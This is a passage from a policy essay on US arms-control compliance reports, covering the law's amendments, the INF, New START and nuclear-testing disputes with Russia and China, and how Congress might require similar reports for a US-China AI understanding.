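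Others on their side were less careful. The Congressional Record's *Arms Control* index lists an article that a member of Congress had printed in June 1986 under the headline "Soviet Arms-Control 'Violations' May Be Imaginary". Roberts blames both the people who treated every allegation as proof that arms control was a delusion and those who ignored the allegations because they distrusted whoever was making them. He thinks the quarrel did lasting damage abroad, because the failure to prove the yellow rain charge led many allies to conclude that the United States could not be trusted with evidence.

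### What the admission of 1989 changed

Shevardnadze's admission proved that Soviet officials had lied about the radar for six years, as Helms, McClure and Symms had been saying. Moscow also agreed to tear the radar down without conditions, which met part of the demand in the senators' 1985 letter. The SS-25 stayed in service, but few senators still saw it as a reason to refuse new agreements. In October 1992 the Senate approved START by 93 to 6.

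The admission could be used to argue for or against missile defence. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the rationale the radar had given SDI "has now vanished". Within ten days of the speech, the Heritage Foundation's Fisher (1989) argued in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* that Moscow should now confess to more. He wrote that the Soviet Union could deploy a national defence in about two years, and that there were signs it would build close to 3,000 interceptors, when the treaty allowed 100. Two years later the Soviet Union was falling apart and had not deployed such a defence, but Fisher's general point, that defences would insure a country against cheating on offensive weapons, did not depend on these figures.

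The demolition was harder to reconcile with Wallop's argument than with Iklé's. Iklé's basic claim held up, since five years of detection and complaint achieved little until the United States linked the radar to START. But this linkage, unlike higher military spending or withdrawal, could work only if Moscow believed that Washington would sign the treaty once the radar was gone. A government that opposed all arms control could not have used it. Wallop had seen continuing negotiations as a reason why democracies never respond to violations, but in this case the United States used them to respond.

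He could fairly answer that it took six years and needed a leader like Gorbachev. Roberts gives this some support. In 2001, Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime, and he counted Russia among the countries that had needed one.

The findings could settle only part of the argument, because they bore on just one of conservatives' two complaints, that Moscow could not be trusted. A government can act on evidence of that with inspectors, penalties or a refusal to sign. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* took roughly this line, saying that the United States could go on observing SALT II if the Soviet Union observed all of it too. Iklé, though suspicious of Moscow, told Weinberger in 1986 that he had quietly begun work on a proposal for both sides to give up all their ballistic missiles over about 15 years.

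The other complaint was that the treaties were bad deals even if both sides kept them. Another Heritage paper, Asman's *The Limits of Arm Control* (1983), argued that more than a decade of talks had mainly assured Soviet superiority in important areas. Wallop's complaint about the SS-17 and SS-19 was of this kind. Compliance findings could not settle it, because even if Moscow had broken no rules, it would still have been gaining its advantage legally. People who held both views tended to cite the violations, which were easier to explain to voters than launcher ceilings, so it was often hard to tell whether a speaker would still object to the treaties if the cheating stopped.

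Conservative analysts are still working on Iklé's question. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* compares responses to violations in four cases: Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. The institute (2021) says it chose historical cases in which the violations are not in dispute. That makes the responses easier to compare, but Reagan and his advisers had to choose their response while Moscow was still denying all the charges, some of which were wrong.

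## What does the law require today, and what have the reports since 1991 achieved?

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, U.S. law still required a yearly report on whether it was keeping its agreements. Congress repealed that requirement in December 1993 and passed a broader one the following April. The newer requirement has been amended several times and is now section 2593a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

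Under this section, the president must send a compliance report to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress by 15 April each year. Reagan signed the findings he sent to Congress, but the president delegated the job in 2003 and the State Department now does it.

The secretary of state prepares the report with the concurrence of the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The secretary must also consult the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Because the director must agree, it would now be harder for a president to keep a charge that the CIA rejected, as Reagan did over Soviet nuclear tests in 1987.

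For every agreement on which there are compliance questions, the report must include:

- a description of each significant issue, and of what the United States has done and plans to do to resolve it with the other country;
- an assessment of any damage to American security and other interests;
- recommendations for repairing the damage and reducing the problem.

If two reports in a row find that a country is breaking its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States, the second must also assess what it would take to compensate for the violations. Congress has in effect required the executive branch to answer Iklé's question about what to do after detection, but nothing in the section obliges the president to follow the recommendations.

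The main text must be unclassified, with classified annexes where needed. The annexes must summarise in detail what the intelligence agencies know about possible violations. Some findings may appear only in the annexes, so the public edition may not list every American charge.

The report must also judge whether the United States has complied and list any substantive questions about American conduct. The latest edition available, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), devotes about four pages to this. Reagan gave it a single sentence in 1986 and reached the same verdict, that the United States complied with everything. The department writes that it reviewed American conduct whenever another country formally raised a "legitimate" concern, but it decides for itself which concerns are legitimate, and the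 public text does not list any such concerns.

### What the amendments were for

The code records each change to the law but not the reasons, so the last column of this table is inference, though most of it is fairly safe.

| Year | What Congress changed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Replaced the Soviet-only report with one on all countries, and added a discussion of nuclear proliferation | The Soviet Union no longer existed, and other countries' weapons programmes were a growing worry |
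| 1998 | Moved authorship from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to the secretary of state, and required the intelligence director's concurrence | Congress was abolishing the agency |
| 1999 | Added political commitments, a list of "each and every question" about compliance, and a duty to keep reporting an issue until it is resolved | Issues could drop out of the reports without explanation |
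| 2002 | Moved the deadline from 31 January to 15 April | One month was too short to review a whole year |
| 2013 | Added more committees and a yearly briefing | Only the Speaker and one Senate chairman had been entitled to the report |
| 2014 | Let the secretary of defence start a review of a suspected violation missing from the latest report | The State Department had been slow to report a Russian missile |
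| 2015 | Replaced the briefing with a back-up report by the director of national intelligence | The State Department kept missing the deadline |

The 1993–94 change partly formalized what the reports were already doing. The January 1993 report, as the New Paradigms Forum quotes it, had warned that "a number of nations" were disregarding their commitments on biological and nuclear weapons.

The 1999 requirement to carry issues forward was the most useful of these changes. Earlier reports could quietly drop a doubtful charge, as happened in 1990 with the charge about Soviet nuclear tests. Now any significant question raised in a report since 1995 must be discussed in every later report until the State Department has told Congress in detail how it was resolved.

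The 2025 edition has several entries that carry out this duty and keep unresolved cases before Congress. It still includes an entry on Burma's past nuclear work, although the department found no evidence of a violation, reported no new concerns and referred readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details. The department also still finds Syria in violation over an undeclared reactor destroyed in 2007.

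The State Department writes the report and also conducts the diplomacy, so it may have reasons to leave a suspicion out. The 2014 amendment lets the Pentagon force a review in such cases. If the secretary of defence has "substantial reason to believe" that another country may be breaking a treaty in a way that threatens the United States, and the latest report omits the case, the secretary must notify the president. The president must then refer the case to the secretary of state for a review by several agencies, and Congress must get the result within 60 days of the referral.

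Under the 2015 amendment, if the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. This assessment covers only other countries, and the director does not have to assess damage or recommend a response. The threat of the assessment probably matters more than its text, because if the State Department is late, another agency may tell Congress first.

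### The ban on federal contracts

In late 2016 Congress passed what is now section 2593e, which attached a penalty to the findings. Within 30 days of the annual report, the secretary of the treasury must identify companies and people who contributed to a violation and are from a country the report finds "not in full compliance". The secretary must also name anyone, from any country, who gave them material support. With some exceptions, the president must then bar federal agencies from signing, renewing or extending contracts with all those named. In 2018 the government began asking many bidders to certify that they had not taken part in such violations.

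This ban is nearly automatic, as Iklé would have wanted, but it does little to reduce what the violator gains. A Russian missile factory does not sell to the Pentagon, so losing the right to does not hurt it. The ban's main practical use is probably that it could worry suppliers in third countries that also do business with the US government.

The ban does not apply to companies from countries that cooperate closely with American intelligence, however badly those countries comply. A "compliance concern" does not trigger the ban either, so officials who want to avoid the penalty have a reason to choose that weaker term, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done so. Because the 30 days start when the report reaches Congress, no new names are added in a year without a report.

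### Missing, late and thin editions

The State Department published no compliance reports between the 2005 and 2010 editions. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford's 2020 survey of the reports, hosted by the New Paradigms Forum, goes straight from one to the other. The 2010 edition therefore had to judge Russia's conduct under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, for all of 2004 to 2008. It also missed the new deadline. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's library entry for it, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2010), carries the date 29 July.

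The 2012 edition came out in August, the 2014 edition in July and the full 2019 edition in August. In 2020 the department released a summary on the deadline, but the full report was late, reportedly because of the pandemic, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours arms control.

The delays matter because each report covers the calendar year before it. If something happens in January 2018 and the next full report arrives in August 2019, members of Congress wait 19 months for the public finding and may pass two defence budgets in the meantime.

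Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". They said it was about a third as long as the 2005 edition and contained few firm conclusions. They also said it did not mention Russian help for Iran's missile programme, although a senior Pentagon official had told a congressman that it would include more on the subject. It also left out Chinese and Russian low-yield nuclear tests, which a bipartisan commission had mentioned in 2009, and Russian press reports that a missile called the R-500 could fly farther than the INF Treaty allowed.

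Their complaint about the INF Treaty was sound. Two years later the State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty, although with a different missile. Their wider complaint is harder to judge, because an ambiguous finding may be the honest one. Spring and Dodge partly conceded this when they suggested that the United States might lack the satellites and sensors to reach firmer conclusions. But they were unfair to list the Krasnoyarsk radar among violations that the government had ignored or tolerated, because it had pressed Moscow about the radar for six years.

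The changes in the findings on Russia are a better reason for concern. In 2005 the State Department judged that Russia was maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. In 2010 it saw "no indications" that Russian research had a purpose inconsistent with the Biological Weapons Convention, though it could not tell what had become of the Soviet programme. By 2025 it again found that Russia had an offensive programme, and it wrote that Russia had absorbed the Soviet one rather than dismantling it. The department also found Russia's chemical weapons declarations in violation in 2003 and 2005, but in 2010 it was "unable to ascertain" whether they were complete.

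Both softer findings came in the Obama administration's first report, when it was trying to improve relations with Moscow. New evidence may explain the changes, but readers can't check this from the public texts. Politics can't explain everything, since the Trump administration's 2020 summary was still cautious about biological weapons.

The wording has become clearer in one respect. In the 1980s the reports used "violation" for both broken treaties and broken political promises. The U.S. State Department now keeps "violation" and "compliance" for legal obligations and uses "adherence" for political ones. It has also replaced "probable" and "likely" violations with "compliance concerns", for cases where it has reason for suspicion but has not reached a conclusion. It no longer includes findings that relate only to possible future violations, which would rule out the 1987 warning that the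 Soviet Union "may be preparing" a national missile defence.

These changes remove the worst problem with the old nuclear test finding, which called a violation "likely" when half the agencies disagreed. But "concern" covers everything from a vague suspicion to near certainty, and it still mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the law. If the old grades were assigned honestly, readers learned more from "probable" than they now learn from a statement that China's toxin research "raises concerns".

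It is unclear whether the State Department issued a report in 2026. The latest publicly known edition, from April 2025, covers 2024, the last full year of the Biden administration. If the department missed the deadline, the law required an intelligence report by 15 June. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate in March that the department had merged its arms control bureau, which led the work on the 2025 edition, with its nonproliferation bureau.

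### Small corrections

The reports since 1991 record some successes, most of them small. In 1991 the United States complained that the Soviet Union had transferred SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned, to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The governments eventually settled the matter. Ukraine fixed an early problem with its Open Skies flights, and Russia fixed a few of its own. In each case the violation was minor and the other government wanted the agreement to last. It is hard to know how much the reports contributed, because American diplomats were raising the same complaints in private.

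Some findings served as early warnings. In January 1993 the government noted press allegations that Russia had developed a new nerve agent more powerful than VX, and said it could not tell whether they were true. This was the first mention in the reports of what became known as novichok, the type of agent Russia used in an attempted assassination in Britain in 2018.

Larger violations went uncorrected. Russia stopped carrying out the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and the reports listed it as in violation every year. In 2023 Russia withdrew and the United States suspended its obligations. The State Department reported Russian restrictions on Open Skies flights for years before the United States left that treaty in 2020.

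### Russia's INF missile

According to Ford, Russia was openly interested in ending or changing the INF Treaty by 2004. By the mid-2000s it had probably begun secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the treaty's ban. Russia started flight tests in 2008. American officials first raised the missile with Moscow in May 2013, and the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014.

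Meanwhile, the reports of 2010 to 2013 each said that "no issues" had been raised under the treaty. That was literally true, since the United States had not yet complained during the years they covered. But Russia was testing a missile that violated the treaty, and a member of Congress reading those reports would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The range of Russia's missile was harder to prove to the public than the location of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The INF Treaty allowed tests of sea-based and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each type of test looked legal by itself, but by combining them Russia developed a missile that could fly a banned distance from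 a mobile launcher. The evidence was tracking data that the US government kept secret, and officials did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017.

Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher to journalists and foreign officers, and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. The display was even less informative than the 1987 tour of the radar, because observers could not determine the missile's range by looking at its container.

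Russia made a countercharge, as the Soviet Union had with Thule and Fylingdales. It said that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. The test used a launcher of the same family, and Moscow presented this as proof. The test was legal by then, and the Pentagon said the system in Romania was different, but the test made the American denial look less credible.

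Congress responded to the finding much as it had to those of the 1980s, by asking for more reports. In December 2014 it required a report within 90 days on whether the missile was a material breach and whether staying in the treaty still served American interests. It also asked for briefings every six months until Russia complied. In 2017 it ordered the director of national intelligence to notify it within 15 days of determining that Russia had developed, tested or deployed a system inconsistent with the treaty.

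The two governments discussed the missile in the treaty's joint commission in 2016 and 2017, without result, and Russia deployed several battalions of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) recounts that the United States declared Russia in material breach in December 2018. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

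In 1988 some of Reagan's advisers feared that declaring a material breach of the ABM Treaty would signal that the United States intended to leave it. When the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in 2018, it did intend to leave. It gave Russia six months to scrap a missile that Russia had spent a decade developing and had already deployed, a demand Russia was very unlikely to meet. The Trump administration also wanted to leave because China had many such missiles and the treaty did not limit them.

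The finding did not restore compliance, but it was useful because it helped the United States withdraw from the INF Treaty with its allies' support. NATO governments publicly agreed that Russia was in violation. The outcome differed from Krasnoyarsk because the two governments had different interests, and how well the Americans proved their case mattered little. Gorbachev wanted START, and the radar was unfinished and of little military value. Russia's missile was finished and useful, and Putin's government had wanted to be free of the treaty for at least ten years before the finding.

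### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. When the Senate approved the treaty, it added its own reporting requirement. According to the Biden administration's last report on the treaty (U.S. State Department, 2025), the president had to tell two Senate committees by 31 January each year how the reductions were going and certify that Russia was complying.

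A duty to certify compliance, unlike a duty to report violations, makes missing information count against the other country. An official cannot certify that Russia complied without enough information to believe it, whereas a report on violations may list none if the evidence is poor.

For years the administration could easily certify that Russia was complying with New START. Ford's 2020 paper treats strategic arms as the one area in which Russia had consistently kept its agreements since the Cold War. Inspections stopped in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections and avoiding talks on the problem. Faulkner, in *US accuses Russia of non-compliance with major nuclear arms control treaty*, noted that the department did not accuse Russia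 of exceeding the warhead limit. Three weeks after the department's finding, Putin announced that he was suspending Russia's participation but promised to keep to the limits.

This was the easiest finding to establish, because the Americans knew whether Russia was letting their inspectors in, and Moscow did not deny the refusal. It required no satellite photographs or argument about a missile's range. But the violation made everything else harder to check. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports the department's warning that, without inspections and data exchanges, there were "significant gaps" in its ability to monitor Russian forces.

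The American response was close to what Weinberger had wanted in 1985. The U.S. State Department says that in 2023 the United States withheld its own twice-yearly data, notifications and missile-test telemetry, refused to help with Russian inspections, and revoked inspectors' visas. The department called these steps lawful, proportionate and reversible countermeasures, and offered to end them if Russia returned to compliance. The United States kept to the limits on warheads and launchers. It did not declare a material breach, which the Pentagon had thought in 1988 was not legally necessary for such responses.

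The countermeasures were sensible, but they did not bring Russia back. They withheld information that Russia had already decided to do without, so they did it little harm, and they did not improve American verification. Moscow tied its refusal to American support for Ukraine, which Washington would not give up for the sake of inspections.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended, without inspections. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia has said it will hold its forces steady for now if the United States does the same. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Schneider (2026) argues that Trump made the right decision.

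Both sides have reasonable arguments. A limit is worth less without inspections, and accepting this one would have let Russia keep the part of the treaty it liked. But each country can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and a rough limit on both may be better than none. Reagan faced a similar choice over SALT II and kept to its limits until 1986.

The United States had much less leverage in the New START dispute than it had over Krasnoyarsk. In 1988 it could refuse to sign START until the radar came down. In 2023 Russia did not badly want any new treaty, so the United States had nothing to withhold. New START was also due to expire in three years whatever Russia did.

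### Nuclear tests too small to measure

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and others take this to mean zero yield. An experiment is legal if its chain reaction dies out, and illegal if the reaction becomes supercritical, meaning that it sustains itself and grows, even if it releases very little energy. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, explains that "hydronuclear" tests are illegal under this standard.

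The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. All three have said they will not test, but these commitments are political, not legally binding. The one binding rule that the State Department cites against Russia comes from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which requires each side to notify the other of planned nuclear weapons tests. The dispute used to be about that treaty's 150-kiloton limit. It is now about whether Russia should have given notice of tests so small that seismologists abroad might not detect them.

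In 2010 the State Department saw no sign that any nuclear power was breaking its moratorium on nuclear testing. In 2019 it said that Russia had carried out tests that produced nuclear yield. In 2020 it repeated the finding but added that it did not know "how many, if any" such experiments Russia had carried out in 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, the department provided no further information, and many experts doubted the charge. Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, denied the accusation.

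The Biden administration repeated the finding about Russian testing in its first report, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. This is some evidence that the charge was not just a Trump administration talking point, because the new officials could read the intelligence and had no obvious wish to accuse Russia. But two administrations can be wrong about the same secret evidence, as several were about Soviet yields between 1976 and 1990.

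By 2025 the State Department's public report added nothing new on testing. The department said it remained concerned about Russia and China because of past issues and a lack of openness. In October 2025, Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), he was probably referring to the finding in the 2021 report.

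On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

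A second official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the event and a seismic magnitude of 2.75. There is a rough way to check whether this is plausible. Using the formula for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock is also old and hard,

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −2.27, so Y ≈ 0.005 kilotons,

or about 5 tons. Seismologists derived the formula from much larger explosions, so this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Liang cites a 2012 study by the National Academy of Sciences which found that decoupling in rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An apparent 5 tons could therefore hide a real explosion of

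5 × 20 = 100 to 5 × 40 = 200 tons.

This fits the American account fairly well. But the calculation assumes that the event was an explosion, and that is the point in dispute.

The treaty's monitoring organisation detected two very small events on that day, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network could reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, that these events were far smaller, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the region of China's Lop Nur test site at the stated time. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which is typical of an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. PISM, a Polish research institute, noted in *Alleged Violation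 of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

The way the charge became public is also a reason for caution. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out that the State Department's April 2025 report, published nearly five years after the alleged event, did not mention any such test. The test may have been in a classified annex, or the agencies may have reached their conclusion later. But the charge was made in a speech, which, unlike the report, does not require the intelligence director's concurrence or a separate statement of the obligation, the evidence and the remaining doubt. The charge would be more convincing if it had gone through that process.

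The public evidence for the alleged Chinese test is very weak compared with the evidence on Krasnoyarsk. Anyone could eventually buy a picture of the radar, and the Soviet claim that it tracked satellites was detailed enough for American analysts to check. The signal attributed to the Chinese test is faint and might have come from an earthquake. China has only denied the allegation, which is all it could do even if it were innocent. Very low-yield tests are "nearly undetectable", according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), so more satellites or seismic stations might not settle the matter.

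Reagan used the radar finding to demand that the Soviet Union correct its violation, whereas in August 2026 Yeaw said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume American testing while also pursuing arms control, according to Salem (2026) in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. Iklé thought that merely matching a violator was too weak a response, and in this case it might well help the violator. The United States has carried out over 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so China probably has more to learn from new ones. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the UN disarmament chief warned at a UN meeting that month that resuming tests could set off an arms race.

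Under the CTBT, any member that suspects a small explosion could ask for an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, where inspectors could look for radioactive gases and signs of an underground cavity. In 1988 this kind of access let the Americans correct their estimates of Soviet yields. Floyd pointed out in February that the treaty's inspections will not be available until it enters into force. Nine more countries must ratify it first, including the United States, Russia and China.

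## Could Congress demand such reports for an AI agreement, and what could they show?

Congress has several ways to require a compliance report on the promises that the United States and China have recently begun to make to each other about artificial intelligence (AI), though nobody seems to have publicly proposed one. Whether the report could contain firm findings would depend largely on what the two governments had promised, and they have mostly not published any agreed text. By contrast, when American and Chinese officials argue about a seismic signal from 2020, they can refer to the text of a treaty.

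### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their officials held talks on AI around the time of the Washington visit (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), although Trump was publicly rejecting limits on the technology.

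The White House released the results late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting next by November, and would set up a channel for contacting each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other.

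*Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced the same two steps. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua called it artificial intelligence. The name hardly matters, but a compliance report has to start by stating the obligation, and each government had published only its own summary.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But by November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two countries would share methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts,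 as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

Bessent announced a third promise on television after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A small drone that chose its own target would break the first version but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

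### What members of Congress have asked for

Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 18 September. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims: shared standards and "red lines", a standing crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. None is about checking whether either country keeps its commitments. The crisis channel comes closest, since the two governments would also use it to report "anomalous events".

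Five days later 17 Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked Trump to go further and seek a formal agreement on how companies and governments develop, test and use advanced AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on ways to verify arms limits.

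The comparison with the Soviet talks is fair, but 15 years passed between the ABM Treaty, which relied on satellites, and the INF Treaty, which used inspectors. The senators asked the two governments to discuss technical ways of checking but did not choose one. Neither group is on record asking for regular compliance reports.

Other proposals would change only American law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban "superintelligence" and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. The bill would put no duty on China, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass.

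| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Annual compliance report on arms control | Law |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Announced by both governments in September 2026 |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed in November 2026 |
| Formal AI agreement with technical verification | Proposal by 17 senators |
| Shared red lines and a crisis channel | Proposal by 29 House members, partly overtaken by the September announcement |
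| Ban on superintelligence | Proposal in a bill |
| Compliance report on an AI agreement | No known proposal |

### Would an AI deal count as arms control?

The simplest route would be to use existing law. The U.S. Code requires the secretary of state to judge whether other countries keep "all arms control, nonproliferation, and disarmament agreements or commitments" in which the United States takes part. The same chapter defines arms control to include limiting, controlling or inspecting "armed forces and armaments of all kinds" under an international agreement.

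A promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions fits this definition fairly well, because it concerns how armed forces operate. It would not matter that the promise is only political, because the section covers the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement for limiting missile exports. An agreement to keep dangerous AI models away from third parties, one of the House Democrats' aims, could plausibly count as nonproliferation.

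A limit on training civilian models would fit badly, because the companies that train them are not armed forces and a model is not obviously an armament, even if someone could use it to attack computer networks. The State Department's lawyers could argue either way.

An administration would also have a reason not to call its AI deal arms control. Another section of the same chapter bars the government from limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with Congress's approval, so the administration might have to submit the deal to Congress. Using that label might also trigger the ban on federal contracts for Chinese companies that contributed to a violation.

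The wording also has a smaller gap, because the judgement on other countries' conduct covers "agreements or commitments" but the list of "each and every question" about compliance covers only agreements. The duty to keep reporting an issue until it is resolved depends on that list. The State Department could therefore report one year that China had broken a political promise on AI, then argue the next year that it need not mention the matter.

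Congress could remove these doubts with one sentence saying that the section applies to any understanding with China on AI, binding or not.

### A treaty condition or a clause in the defence bill

If a president submitted an AI agreement as a treaty, the Senate could make reports a condition of its consent, as it did with New START. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it regulates an industry run by private companies. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 to 26 with 28 conditions, one of which requires a yearly report on compliance. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can demand such conditions.

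This route is weak because the president decides whether to submit a treaty. The president doesn't need the Senate's consent for an informal arrangement, such as one that a cabinet member describes on television.

Congress could instead put the requirement in the annual defence authorisation, the kind of bill that created the yearly report on Soviet compliance in 1985. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) says that by mid-October the House had passed its 2027 version and a Senate committee had approved another. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported in September that the bill was stuck until after the elections. Senators had agreed to attach export controls on AI chips to it, so the bill can carry AI measures. However, none of the measures Roll Call describes concerns compliance with an AI agreement.

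Presidents seldom veto the defence bill, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him. But presidents do not always accept every clause. The 2019 defence act required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. In 2020 the administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that the clause was unconstitutional. A duty to report is easier to defend as constitutional, since it leaves the president free to make and end agreements.

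A reporting requirement also needs to outlast the agreement it covers. Congress required the INF notifications only "so long as the INF Treaty remains in force", so they ended when the United States withdrew, at a time when members might have wanted to know how many missiles Russia was building.

Members could also use an existing law to get the text. Since 2023, it has required the State Department to send Congress important non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements. The department must do so if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks in writing. Gregory Meeks, who led the House letter, holds one of those positions. It is less clear whether an understanding that two leaders reached in conversation counts as an instrument.

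### The stricter model: the Iran review act

Congress faced a similar problem in 2015. President Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme with Iran and five other powers, and he planned to treat the result as a political commitment that needed no vote in Congress. Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Obama had threatened a veto but dropped the threat after senators softened the bill.

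The act applied to any nuclear agreement with Iran "regardless of the form it takes", whether binding or not. It worked in stages:

- The president had five days to send Congress the text and an assessment of whether the United States could verify it.
- Congress then had 30 days to review the deal, or 60 if it arrived in the summer, and the president could not lift sanctions imposed by law during that time.
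- If the president received credible information about a possible significant breach, he had ten days to tell Congress and another 30 to decide whether it was a material breach.
- Every 90 days the president had to decide whether he could certify that Iran was keeping the deal.
- If he did not certify, Congress had 60 days in which it could use a fast procedure to restore the sanctions.

The president had to certify four things. The first three were that Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing" the agreement, that it had not committed a material breach and failed to cure it, and that it had not taken any action, open or secret, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme. The fourth, which was different in kind, was that suspending sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American security.

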